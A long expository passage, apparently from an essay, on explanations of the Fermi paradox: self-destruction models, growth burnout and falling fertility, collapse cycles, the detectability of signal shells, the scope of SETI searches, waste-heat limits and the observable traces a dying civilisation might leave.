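His model has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end the civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does so, whether on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that the civilisation is still communicating after y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

For small P, the median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P), and the mean is about 1 / (E × P). "Ending" here means that the civilisation stops communicating, whether or not it goes extinct.

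Sotos estimates that about two people could destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median lifetime of at least 1,000 years, the chance of each leader doing so must be no more than about 0.035% a year. Biotechnology could give far more people this ability. Sotos counted more than 1.5 million names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Most of these people could not build a lethal organism today, but he treats their number as a rough measure of how many might exploit some future technique.

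With E at a million and P at one in a billion, the yearly risk is 0.1%. The median lifetime is about 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one civilisation in 10²⁴ is still communicating. Sotos estimates that the visible universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so he concludes that biotechnology could account for the whole Great Filter.

That conclusion requires every civilisation to have the same E and P. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 brings E × P close to zero, through reliable defences or by never letting the technology spread. After 56,000 years, about one in 1,000 is left instead of one in 10²⁴. Sotos points out that if P varies among the people within a civilisation, the civilisation dies sooner than its average P would suggest, because a single determined destroyer is enough. Variation between civilisations has the opposite effect, since the safest ones survive and soon make up nearly all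 that remain. Sotos also accepts that nobody can work out P for extraterrestrials from first principles.

Sotos expected the objection that defences would eventually catch up, and gave several replies. New attacks may keep appearing. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. A defence also has to be manufactured, distributed and used in time, and the institutions that decide when to use it could come under attack. These are good reasons to expect a long period of danger, but weaker reasons to expect that almost no civilisation survives it.

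Sotos's model also assumes that every attack succeeds. He summarises an earlier, less drastic model by Cooper. It starts with ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an organism that kills about half the population. In this model, the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000.

### Growth that cannot last

Other explanations attribute collapse to growth, which every successful species might be expected to pursue. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) starts from the fact that exponential growth in resource use cannot continue for ever on a finite planet. It suggests that the same may be true of growth through the Galaxy, in which case a civilisation either slows down or collapses. Human societies have done both. Easter Island's population is thought to have fallen sharply after its people used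 up their resources, while other societies have managed theirs for a long time.

Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that the absence of settlers rules out only civilisations that grow fast and keep growing. They do not claim that civilisations nearly always die. Those that slow down could survive and still send radio signals or small probes. Their argument therefore does little to explain why we hear nothing, and if slow growth makes civilisations last longer, N should be higher.

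It is also less effective against settlement than it looks. In Michael Hart's scenario, a frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. The volume behind a steadily moving frontier grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. But a frontier a thousand times slower would still cross the same distance in only 650 million years. To stay out of sight, civilisations would have to stop spreading, spread extraordinarily slowly, or collapse.

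Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism that would make the crisis unavoidable. They rely on research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues into how cities change with size. Many quantities that come from social contact, including wages, patents and crime, grow faster than population. They are proportional to the population raised to a power β of about 1.2, so doubling a city's population multiplies them by about 2.3. In a growth equation with β above 1, population and demand for resources become infinite within a finite time. Since that is impossible, the city must collapse unless a major innovation resets its growth, and even then it heads for another crisis.

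Each crisis comes sooner than the last. The interval between resets is proportional to 1 / N^(β − 1), where N is the population at the latest reset. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a species connected by something like the internet would behave as one global city. Eventually it would need innovations faster than it could produce them, and would collapse in what they call burnout. The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which the civilisation sees the danger and chooses stability over unlimited growth.

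If β is 1.2, however, the intervals between crises shorten slowly, falling to about a quarter of their length when the population grows a thousandfold. Wong and Bartlett calculate that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could in theory continue for ever if it met every deadline. The series of crises ends by a fixed date only if β is above 2. They think communication between machines might push β higher, but they call this speculative.

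Wong and Bartlett's hypothesis predicts two groups of civilisations, one very short-lived and the other lasting much longer. They consider the relative size of the groups irrelevant to the silence, because neither would colonise the Galaxy. That is reasonable for the absence of galaxy-wide expansion, but the relative size does matter for the absence of signals. If 1% of civilisations awakened and remained detectable for 100 million years, we would be back to about a thousand of them in the Galaxy. To explain the absence of signals, the hypothesis needs awakened civilisations to be quiet as well as stable, and Wong and Bartlett do suggest that they might be difficult or impossible to detect.

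Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern found in cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. Governments can regulate growth, and societies can learn from others that reached a crisis earlier. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than population, with β at about 0.87. They also dispute the historical examples of Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, which declined but left much of their knowledge and resources to neighbouring or later societies, so human civilisation as a whole has never collapsed.

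Some of their optimism about future governments is as speculative as the theory they criticise. But they only need to show that a small fraction of civilisations would keep growing safely, and Wong and Bartlett give no reason why that fraction should be as small as 1 in 100,000. They acknowledge that city-like societies may be a peculiarity of life on Earth.

### Too few children

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that a prosperous species could die out by having too few children. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. Dougan extrapolates the trend to a long-term rate of 1.35, at which the population would drop below 10,000 shortly after the year 3000. If the rate settled at 0.6 instead, the population would fall that low by about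 2434.

Dougan suggests that the same thing might happen elsewhere if a species has no predators, has technology that keeps most infants alive, can control its own reproduction, and becomes comfortable enough that raising offspring competes with other attractive ways to live. These conditions are more general than conditions specific to human politics, although he admits that the argument draws heavily on our own case.

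The weakest assumption is that low fertility persists in every group for centuries. Suppose that 0.1% of today's population, about eight million people, belonged to communities that grew by 1% a year and whose children stayed. After 500 years they would number more than a billion. In Dougan's main forecast, the whole human population has fallen to about ten million by then. Real communities may stop growing or lose members, but the selection effect is the same one that led Hanson to expect expansion.

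Dougan considers a recovery possible but says there is no evidence for it, and he expects machines to keep life comfortable enough that birth rates stay low. His evidence covers about sixty years in one species. To explain why civilisations don't expand, he also has to assume that the machines stop working once their makers are gone.

### Collapse is not extinction

Many of these disasters would leave survivors. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that a collapsed population may survive in smaller numbers, and Wong and Bartlett think people or another intelligent species would probably build cities again after burnout. A filter that destroys technology but spares the species has to recur each time the technology returns.

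Most of the ten futures that Blanco and colleagues simulated go through this kind of cycle. They ran each future 200 times over 1,000 simulated years and measured its duty cycle, the fraction of that time the civilisation was active. "Living with the Land", a society with scarce resources and slow recovery, had the lowest duty cycle, 38%, and collapsed between six and seven times on average. "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian society, collapsed nearly ten times, while "Ouroboros" collapsed about twice and was active 87% of the time.

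Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. "Transhumanism" avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" could not collapse, because Blanco and colleagues had set both the risk of disaster and the rate of resource use to zero in those two. Most of the other values are also assumptions, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of how often civilisations collapse.

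They then varied the inputs. In most of the collapsing futures, the two that mattered most were how fast a civilisation uses up its resources and what share of them is available again after a collapse. Small changes near certain thresholds could turn a mostly dormant civilisation into a mostly active one. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", a high-technology future with a 0.5% yearly risk of disaster, where that risk mattered most.

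To apply this to the Drake equation, they replace L with an effective detectable duration:

L_eff = duty cycle × length of the period considered

For a period of 1,000 years, this gives 380 years for "Living with the Land" and 1,000 for "Golden Age". We can use the formula to compare futures over a fixed period, but not to work out how long a civilisation lasts, because we choose the period in advance. A civilisation that kept up a duty cycle of 0.38 for 100 million years would be detectable for 38 million of them.

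Blanco and colleagues also point out that two intermittent civilisations are both active for only a fraction of the time equal to the product of their duty cycles, or about 14% if each is 0.38. That fraction matters for conversation, but for a search under way now only the other civilisation's duty cycle counts, because we already know that we are active. Blanco and colleagues add that Lindy's law makes detection even less likely, and cite Balbi and Grimaldi as finding that the first signal would last less than a century for any α of 2 or more. But α has to be well above 2 for that. At exactly 2, the first detection could still be of something that lasts hundreds of millions of years.

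In the simulation, civilisations recover from every collapse, but N depends heavily on the chance that a collapse is permanent. Suppose again that one civilisation arises every 1,000 years and that each active period lasts 200 years. If every collapse is permanent, N is 0.2. If a civilisation has an 80% chance of recovering each time, it has five active periods on average and N is 1. With a 99% chance, it averages a hundred active periods and N is 20, which makes an empty Galaxy extremely unlikely. The length of the dormant periods does not affect these averages as long as it is short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

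Recovery also gives a civilisation more chances to escape the cycle for good. If civilisations have ten active periods on average, the chance of escape in each period must be below about one in a million to keep the overall chance below 1 in 100,000. The chance per period might fall over time if earlier periods had used up the most accessible fuels and ores. Otherwise, a disaster that usually leaves survivors has to prevent escape more reliably in each period than one that kills everybody the first time.

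## What can our searches see of civilisations that have come and gone?

If a species transmits in all directions for L years and then stops, its signals keep travelling outwards at the speed of light as a hollow shell L light years thick. Astronomers elsewhere can detect the species only during the L years the shell takes to pass them, and by then the senders may be long dead.

Suppose that a civilisation 30,000 light years away transmits for 200 years. Its signal is passing Earth today only if the transmission began between 30,000 and 30,200 years ago. If it began 31,000 years ago, the last of the signal passed us 800 years ago, before humans had radio, and if it began 29,000 years ago, the first of it will arrive in 1,000 years.

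In *Signal coverage approach to the detection probability of hypothetical extraterrestrial emitters* (2017), the physicist Claudio Grimaldi gives the general condition that a shell of emissions with outer radius R and thickness Δ covers Earth only when our distance from the source is between R − Δ and R. R grows by one light year every year, while Δ stays the same.

### Why the number of signals reaching us equals N

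Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues (2018), in *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy*, found that the delay does not break the link between N, the average number of civilisations active at one time, and the number we could detect. Their group, which included Frank Drake, modelled the Galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light years across. Civilisations appear at random places in the disc at a steady rate, b, and each transmits for L years. Adding up the area each shell covers and dividing by the area of the disc gives the average number of shells over any one spot. This average is b × L, which equals N, because distance delays each shell but does not change how often shells arrive.

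However, most of the civilisations we could detect no longer exist. If civilisations transmit for 200 years (L = 200), any sender more than 200 light years away will have stopped by the time its signal reaches us. Signals from most of the civilisations transmitting today will not reach us for thousands of years.

Grimaldi and colleagues distinguish lifetimes shorter than 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross the Galaxy, from longer ones. If the lifetime is shorter, each shell of signals is thinner than the Galaxy and covers only a ring of it at any moment. Signals from longer-lived civilisations can fill the whole Galaxy, and the sender is usually still active when we receive them. For example, if L is a million years and the sender is 30,000 light years away, there is a 97% chance it is still transmitting. Even with such a long lifetime, N can be below one. If births are ten million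 years apart, N is 0.1, and no signal is reaching us about nine-tenths of the time.

The number of shells young enough to still be inside the Galaxy is (100,000 + L) × b. With one birth per 1,000 years and L at 200, that is about 100 shells, but on average only 0.2 of them are crossing Earth. Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, puts the average distance from Earth to a possible sender at about 31,000 light years, which implies that about 31 of the 100 shells have yet to reach us. Nearly 70 have already passed Earth, and we can never detect them.

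All this assumes civilisations transmit in every direction. A narrow beam pointing in a random direction would probably miss us, so the average number of signals reaching Earth is proportional to the share of the sky each beam covers.

Grimaldi's 2017 paper points out that signals could cover half the Galaxy while fewer than one, on average, crossed any one place. By the Poisson formula, a 50% chance of no signal corresponds to an average of 0.69. He thought this was perhaps the most compelling argument that Fermi's paradox is not a paradox. But the argument only shows that silence would be unsurprising if N were 0.69, and gives no reason to think that N is that low.

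### The light cone is not a census

Rahvar and Rouhani, who derived the 5,000-year ceiling on lifetimes, also claim that our light cone gives a complete census of the Galaxy's activity over the past 100,000 years. They say signals from any civilisation that broadcast during that time should be reaching us now.

Our past light cone includes events from throughout the last 100,000 years, but only one moment for each star. We see a star 1,000 light years away as it was 1,000 years ago, and a star 50,000 light years away as it was 50,000 years ago. Light from earlier events at either star has already passed us, and light from later events has yet to arrive.

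If one civilisation is born every 1,000 years and L is 200 years, about 100 civilisations transmit in 100,000 years, and the supposed census would include 0.2 of them on average, or one in 500. The share rises with the lifetime, to about 9% if L is 10,000 years and 91% if L is a million. The claim is therefore nearly right for very long-lived civilisations, and Rahvar and Rouhani's conclusion still holds for them. If such civilisations were common and broadcast for much longer than 100,000 years, we should be receiving some of their signals, though our telescopes might not have noticed them.

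The chance of a detection rises only slowly with the length of the search. Radio searches began in 1960, so at best we have seen about 65 years of each star's history. The average number of shells that crossed Earth at some point in those years is b × (L + 65), or about 0.27 in the same example. Even a perfect search, covering the whole sky at every wavelength since 1960, would have had a 77% chance of finding nothing.

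### What an empty sky would rule out

Grimaldi (2023) calculates what would follow if we knew for certain that no artificial signal had crossed Earth in the last 60 years. If Earth is in a gap between shells, the chance that the gap lasts at least τ years is about e^(−b × τ), as long as τ is less than about 60,000 years. This chance does not depend on L, because the gap ends when the next shell arrives, however thick that shell is.

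The limit this puts on b depends on prior assumptions about the rate. Grimaldi tried three, all at least slightly optimistic. Across these assumptions, he found a 95% probability that the Galaxy produces fewer than about one to five new emissions per century. The median wait until the next one reaches Earth ranged from 60 to 1,800 years.

One birth per 1,000 years is only a tenth of the strictest of these limits, so 60 years of complete silence would be only weak evidence against it. Even one emission per century, roughly the limit, would produce 100 million emissions over 10 billion years.

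Leaving out L loses some information, because an empty sky limits b to about 3 / L, which is much stricter than Grimaldi's limit if signals last for many thousands of years.

Signals may also have crossed Earth unnoticed because they were too faint, came at a wavelength nobody was monitoring, or looked natural. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, asked how many signals we must have missed since 1960 for there to be a 95% chance that at least one is detectable now. If signals last 200 years and our telescopes could pick them up from anywhere in the Galaxy, his formula gives six. If they could pick up signals from only 1% of the senders, it gives about 400.

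For signals from within a few hundred light years, the number missed would have to exceed the number of habitable planets there. Grimaldi could avoid this only by assuming that senders cluster tightly around Earth, or that their number in the Galaxy has risen sharply very recently. He concluded that if we have missed signals, our best chance is to search out to several thousand light years, where there would probably be only a few to find.

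### How much have we searched?

Astronomers have made more than 200 searches since 1960, but a search finds a signal only if it covers the right place, frequency and time with enough sensitivity. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) treats these requirements, along with the signal's bandwidth, polarisation and repetition rate, as the dimensions of a "cosmic haystack". The haystack covers transmitters within about 33,000 light years of Earth that are at least as powerful as the Arecibo Observatory's planetary radar.

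By 2018, the large radio searches that Wright and colleagues examined had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space. That is like looking for fish in Earth's oceans by examining 8,000 litres of water, about as much as a small swimming pool holds. One of the searches covered 692 nearby stars, but they say it could not have ruled out even a dense network of million-watt transmitters spaced about a light year apart.

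Jill Tarter and colleagues made a lower estimate in 2010, which depended on how long transmitters last. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their estimate of the fraction searched as 5 × 10⁻²⁶ for a lifetime of 100 years and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for three billion years. If the search space were the Earth's oceans, those fractions would be 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres. If civilisations are short-lived, we have searched even less than the usual comparison with a glass of water suggests.

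These fractions depend heavily on the haystack's boundaries. Doubling the maximum distance in Wright and colleagues' formula makes the haystack 32 times larger and so shrinks the fraction searched, even though the observations are the same. The fraction also gives empty space the same weight as the surroundings of a promising star, so it is not the chance that we would have found something.

Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, used a search of the same 692 stars to estimate how common detectable transmitters could be. The search implied that fewer than about 0.1% of stars within 160 light years have a transmitter that is as powerful as our planetary radars and whose signal is reaching us at the frequencies covered. Applied to the whole Galaxy, that limit allows for anywhere from zero to about ten million signals crossing Earth.

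Grimaldi and Marcy calculated that even if a complete search out to 1,000 light years found nothing, there would still be a greater than 10% chance that more than 100 such signals were typically crossing Earth from farther away. To rule out Arecibo-like transmitters with reasonable confidence, we would have to find none within about 40,000 light years, which would require receivers thousands of times more sensitive than those of 2018.

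Grimaldi (2026) notes that Breakthrough Listen, a search programme that started in 2016, has covered far more of the search space than all the searches of the previous fifty years. The new surveys also look for different kinds of signal. Most earlier ones looked for radio emission within an extremely narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces it. But our own transmitters increasingly spread their power over a wide range, and a search for narrow signals could miss such transmissions.

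In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for such broadband emission from stars within 326 light years, using a sky survey that the Very Large Array in New Mexico began in 2017. He found 51 convincing matches between a star and a radio source. Fifty were known types of natural emitter, and the other source was not at the star. Flares and other magnetic activity can look like a transmitter, so for all but the brightest signals he based his limits on about 33,000 apparently single stars with no sign of strong activity. Fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 of them have a steady transmitter above a billion watts per hertz (power per unit of frequency).

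For a typical star in the survey, Croft could rule out steady emission above 400 million watts per hertz, a million times Earth's combined radio leakage of about 400 watts per hertz. His best limit, for Barnard's Star just six light years away, was still nearly 600 times Earth's leakage.

*All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026), an all-sky search at low radio frequencies, covers many more stars but is less sensitive. At 33 light years, it could detect a transmitter that appeared about six times as powerful as Arecibo's radar. At 3,260 light years, a range that includes about 100 million stars, the transmitter would have to appear 10,000 times more powerful than that.

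### Would we notice another Earth?

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away present-day human technology could detect its own technosignatures. They made fairly generous assumptions about the receivers. For radio signals, they assumed an hour with the Square Kilometre Array, which is still being built, and for industrial gas, 300 hours with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope.

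| Sign of our technology | Greatest distance at which we could detect it |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 light years |
| Deep Space Network (NASA's transmissions to spacecraft) | 65 light years |
| Laser communication with spacecraft | 5.9 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide from vehicles and power plants | 5.7 light years |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 light years |
| City lights | 0.036 light years |

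The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a copy of Earth there would be just too far for us to pick up its mobile-phone networks. We could detect planetary radar from up to 12,000 light years away, but only if its beam pointed at us. Arecibo's main radar beam was about a thirtieth of a degree across and covered roughly one part in 50 million of the sky, and it operated only some of the time. Its earliest signals, sent in the 1960s, have travelled only about 60 light years.

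A civilisation can also become harder to detect as its technology improves. Earth's nitrogen dioxide level in 1980, which Sheikh and colleagues used, was two to three times today's. Huge numbers of weaker radio transmitters have replaced a few powerful broadcasting stations. Grimaldi and colleagues suggest that fibre optics and directed lasers may stop Earth's radio leakage from growing, or even reduce it.

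We can infer little from the lack of Earth-like signals. Astronomers have catalogued about 330,000 stars within 326 light years, which implies about 2,600 within 65 light years, the range at which we could detect transmissions like those of the Deep Space Network. If the Galaxy has 200 billion stars and civilisations like ours are spread evenly among them, more than 70 million would have to exist at the same time for us to expect even one within that range. We would then detect that civilisation only if its beams pointed at us.

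If civilisations destroy themselves soon after they reach our stage, most would never produce anything much brighter than our own signals, so our searches have barely tested whether they exist. But this also weakens the case for short lives, because civilisations that stayed at our level for a million years would be just as hard to see. We could have failed to hear from them even if they were still alive.

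### Waste heat from stars and galaxies

Searches for very large engineering works give much stronger limits. A civilisation that collects a large share of a star's light must eventually give off the energy as heat, mostly as infrared radiation. The collectors are usually called a Dyson sphere, though they could be a swarm of separate satellites. We could see this heat from much farther away than radio leakage, even if the civilisation were not trying to communicate.

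Within our Galaxy, dust and unrelated background objects make the search difficult. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes its team's 2024 search of about five million stars, which picked out a few small, dim ones with unexplained infrared light. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) puts the number at seven and explains how distant dusty galaxies could produce the same effect. WISE, the infrared telescope that supplied the data, has such low resolution that it can merge a nearby star with a galaxy behind it. One estimate found that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven candidates. There is also evidence that, for most of the candidates, the infrared light does not come from exactly where the star is.

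Whole galaxies are a better test of expansion, because a civilisation that collected starlight wherever it spread would change the light from its entire galaxy. An early survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. This limit is weak because few civilisations may ever use that much.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for much smaller amounts of waste heat in 129 nearby galaxies. They fitted each galaxy's brightness at 24 wavelengths with a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole, then checked whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit. Dyson spheres would dim a galaxy's visible starlight and add infrared light, and this combination helps to distinguish them from other infrared sources. To test the method, they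 added simulated waste heat to the data 1,419 times, at levels from zero to 50% of the starlight. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect levels as low as 4% to 5%.

The light from all 129 galaxies can be explained without Dyson spheres. Curtis and colleagues estimated that any Dyson spheres in a typical galaxy with little star formation and no dominant black hole collect less than 0.3% of its starlight. They also concluded that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms collecting a quarter of their starlight. This is about as strict as a sample of 129 allows, because when a search of n galaxies would have caught every case but finds none, the 95% upper limit is about 3 / n, here 2.3%.

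A larger study, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), covered about 20,000 galaxies and gave limits of 1.7% to 2.9% of starlight, depending on the temperature of the waste heat. Curtis and colleagues object that it divided a typical infrared brightness by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way instead of measuring the share for each galaxy. It also left out galaxies whose infrared colours suggested an active black hole or a burst of star formation, although a heavily engineered galaxy could look the same.

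Even the small sample puts an upper limit on q, the fraction of civilisations that go on to expand. Suppose that each galaxy has produced ten million civilisations, as ours would have at one per 1,000 years. If fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain a swarm that collects a quarter of the starlight, then fewer than about one civilisation in 400 million can have started an expansion that produced such a swarm. This assumes that the swarms last, and that most of the civilisations arose early enough to fill their galaxies before the light we now see left them.

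The limit applies to heavy use of starlight, but a civilisation could spread without using much. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If each of the Galaxy's 200 billion stars had a settlement using that much power, their combined waste heat would be about 1% of the Sun's output, far too little for any of these surveys to detect in another galaxy.

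## Would a destroyed civilisation leave traces we could find?

Most searches look for signs of working civilisations. If nearly all civilisations destroy themselves, astronomers might do better to look for the destruction itself or what remains afterwards. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, used the Earth as a test case and worked out how several kinds of self-destruction would look from another star. They left out asteroid impacts and ecological collapse, because either could happen on a planet with no intelligent life.

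### Nuclear war

The world's nuclear weapons have a combined yield of about six million kilotonnes, or 2.5 × 10¹⁹ joules. If they all exploded at once, they would give off a flash of gamma rays lasting a few thousandths of a second. A gamma-ray burst, which comes from a collapsing massive star or the merger of two very dense ones, releases about 10⁴⁴ joules. Stevens and colleagues compared the flash with a burst seen in 1998, about 130 million light years away. The flash would look as bright as that burst only from a distance of about 8 times that between the Earth and the Sun, which is less than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

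The nearest star is about 33,000 times farther away than that. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so the weapons would need about a billion times more energy for anyone there to see the flash. From 1,000 light years, they would need about 60 trillion times more, which is enough to blow the Earth apart.

Fallout would last longer than the flash. Its radiation would ionise the upper air, and Stevens and colleagues expect this to make oxygen's natural green glow about ten times brighter for several years. They suggest instruments modestly better than those of 2015 might detect this, which seems optimistic. Their highest estimate for the glow is about five millionths of a watt per square metre, while the Earth reflects about 100 watts of sunlight per square metre. Isolating the green line in a spectrum would help, but they accept that reflected light would probably still swamp it.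 They also assume a 25-kilotonne bomb on every square kilometre of land. Six million kilotonnes spread over all the land would be 0.04 kilotonnes per square kilometre, about 600 times less.

The explosions would also make nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, and an astronomer could look for the missing ozone in the planet's ultraviolet spectrum. Dust and smoke would darken the air for about ten years. But the dust would hide the other signs, and an asteroid impact can raise just as much dust. To recognise a nuclear war, astronomers would have to know what the planet looked like beforehand and then observe several of these changes within a few years.

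### Disease and self-replicating machines

A natural epidemic tends to die down as its victims become scarce, so Stevens and colleagues consider an engineered virus that kills everyone. Bacteria breaking down the bodies would release methanethiol, a sulphur compound with no known source other than life. Sunlight would soon destroy it, but one of the products is ethane, which absorbs infrared light at wavelengths a telescope could observe.

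If the virus killed only humans, the extra ethane and methane would fade within about a year. The amounts would be small. Even if all the carbon in human bodies turned into methane, it would be less than the Earth now emits in a year. A virus that killed every animal would leave about a hundred times as much dead matter, and the gases would enter the air over about 30 years. Any surviving scavengers would reduce the amount.

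Tiny self-copying machines could leave a longer-lasting trace. In the "grey goo" scenario, such machines use living matter as raw material and either escape control or serve as weapons. Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate that the machines could convert about a quarter of the Earth's biomass within weeks. They also cite later work co-written by Eric Drexler, who first raised the danger. It concluded that sensible design would easily prevent such an accident, though deliberate use would remain a risk.

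The dead machines would be grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across, hanging in the air or piled into dunes. Rain and rivers would take several thousand years to wash them out to sea. Fine grains cast shadows on one another, and those shadows disappear when the light comes from directly behind the observer. This is partly why the Moon brightens by around 40% as it becomes full. A planet covered with artificial sand might brighten in the same way just before it passed behind its star. However, the Moon's dust is natural, so astronomers could conclude from the brightening alone only that the planet was dusty.

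### Pollution

Industrial gases could be easier to interpret. Stevens and colleagues give lifetimes in the air of ten to 100,000 years for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. If a planet had the long-lived CFCs but not the short-lived ones, its industry must have stopped making them. The civilisation could have died out, or it could have phased the gases out, as humans began to do in the late 1980s.

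These gases would be hard to detect. Stevens and colleagues cite a calculation that the James Webb Space Telescope could find CFCs at ten times the Earth's level. Later work, summarised in *SETI in 2022* (2024), found that Webb could do so only under very optimistic assumptions, on planets of small, dim stars. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) reports that some artificial greenhouse gases show up much better at longer infrared wavelengths, which would suit a proposed group of space telescopes, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) found in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere: Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets* that this instrument might reveal industrial CFCs in five imagined futures of our own civilisation.

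A civilisation might also pollute its star by dumping nuclear waste into it. This would leave an excess of certain rare elements, such as praseodymium, that might last more than 100,000 years. In a star like the Sun, the churning outer layers would probably carry most of the waste too deep to see. Stars above about 1.5 times the Sun's mass have thinner churning layers, so the waste from using 0.5% of the Earth's uranium-238 might be enough to detect. But living civilisations can dump waste too, so the excess would not show that a civilisation had died.

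If the Galaxy loses one civilisation every 1,000 years, always to the same cause, the average number of traces in view at any time is the duration of each trace divided by 1,000 years.

| Cause or source | Longest-lasting sign | How long it lasts | Average number in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Dust and smoke | About 10 years | 0.01 |
| Disease that kills only the makers | Gases from decay | About 1 year | 0.001 |
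| Disease that kills all animals | Gases from decay | About 30 years | 0.03 |
| Self-replicating machines | Artificial dust and sand | Several thousand years | Several |
| Industrial gases | CFCs and similar compounds | 10 to 100,000 years | 0.01 to 100 |
| Nuclear waste in the star | Rare elements | More than 100,000 years | More than 100 |

These averages are for a telescope that could examine every planet and star in the Galaxy. Stevens and colleagues expected Webb to be able to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets only out to about 33 light years, which includes roughly 330 of the Galaxy's 200 billion stars. Even with 100 polluted planets in the Galaxy, the chance that one orbits any of those 330 stars is about one in six million. We would expect one that close only if about 6,000 civilisations died in the Galaxy every year, each leaving gases that last 100,000 years.

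### Could the first one we find be dying?

Rare events can dominate what astronomers see if they are bright enough. In December 2025, David Kipping proposed that the first civilisation we detect will probably be an unusually "loud" one, perhaps in its final phase. He called this the Eschatian hypothesis, from a Greek word for last things. Centauri Dreams' *New Uses for the Eschaton* (2025) repeats his comparison with the stars. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants near the end of their lives, although less than 1% of all stars are giants. A galaxy like ours has about two supernovae a century, yet astronomers find thousands every year because supernovae are bright enough to see in other galaxies.

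To find when loud civilisations dominate, suppose that every civilisation is loud for a fraction f of its lifetime and is B times brighter than usual during that time.

1. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so we can detect a loud civilisation √B times farther away.
2. The volume of space within that range is B^(3/2) times larger. A civilisation that becomes 100 times brighter is therefore 1,000 times more detectable.
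3. Only a fraction f of civilisations are loud at any moment, so the ratio of loud detections to quiet ones is about f × B^(3/2).
4. This ratio is greater than one when B is greater than f^(−2/3).

If civilisations are loud for a millionth of the time, B has to exceed 10,000. The loud phase then accounts for f × B, or about 1%, of the energy they emit over their lifetimes.

One per cent sounds modest, but a short-lived civilisation would have very little time to emit it. A millionth of 200 years is less than two hours, and 1% of the energy is two years' worth. The world's nuclear arsenal holds about as much energy as humanity uses in 15 days. If our civilisation lasted 200 years at today's rate of energy use and ended in a two-hour nuclear war, the war would fall short of the condition by a factor of about 50. (This is a rough comparison, because telescopes do not detect all forms of energy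 equally well.)

The derivation also assumes that civilisations are spread evenly in all directions, which isn't true over long distances. Transmissions like those of NASA's Deep Space Network are detectable from 65 light years away. If they were 10,000 times brighter, the range would be 6,500 light years, which extends well beyond the top and bottom of the Galaxy's thin disc. In a flat disc, the number of stars in range grows only with the square of distance, so the ratio becomes f × B. Loud civilisations would then need to be a million times brighter than usual and emit more than half of their lifetime energy while loud. For signals like these, the threshold lies between 1% and 50%.

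Even if Kipping is right about which civilisations we would detect first, we might not detect any. If one civilisation were born in the Galaxy every 1,000 years, there would be only one two-hour outburst to see in that time. Outbursts bright enough to see from other galaxies would give us far more chances, as with supernovae, but nothing on Stevens and colleagues' list is nearly as bright as a supernova. Kipping's advice to watch the whole sky repeatedly for unexplained flashes still seems sensible, because new observatories such as the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile will do much of this anyway.

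### Relics that outlast their makers

A relic could remain detectable for much longer than the civilisation that made it. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) therefore treats a technosignature's lifetime as separate from that of its makers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines L in the Drake equation as the average lifetime of any technosignature.

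Balbi and Ćirković point out that the longer technosignatures last, the fewer must have appeared over 10 billion years for us to expect one to exist now. Ten million are needed if each lasts 1,000 years, but only ten if each lasts a billion. So if ten million civilisations have come and gone, and one in a million left something that lasts a billion years, we should expect one such relic to be in view today, even if its makers survived for only two centuries.

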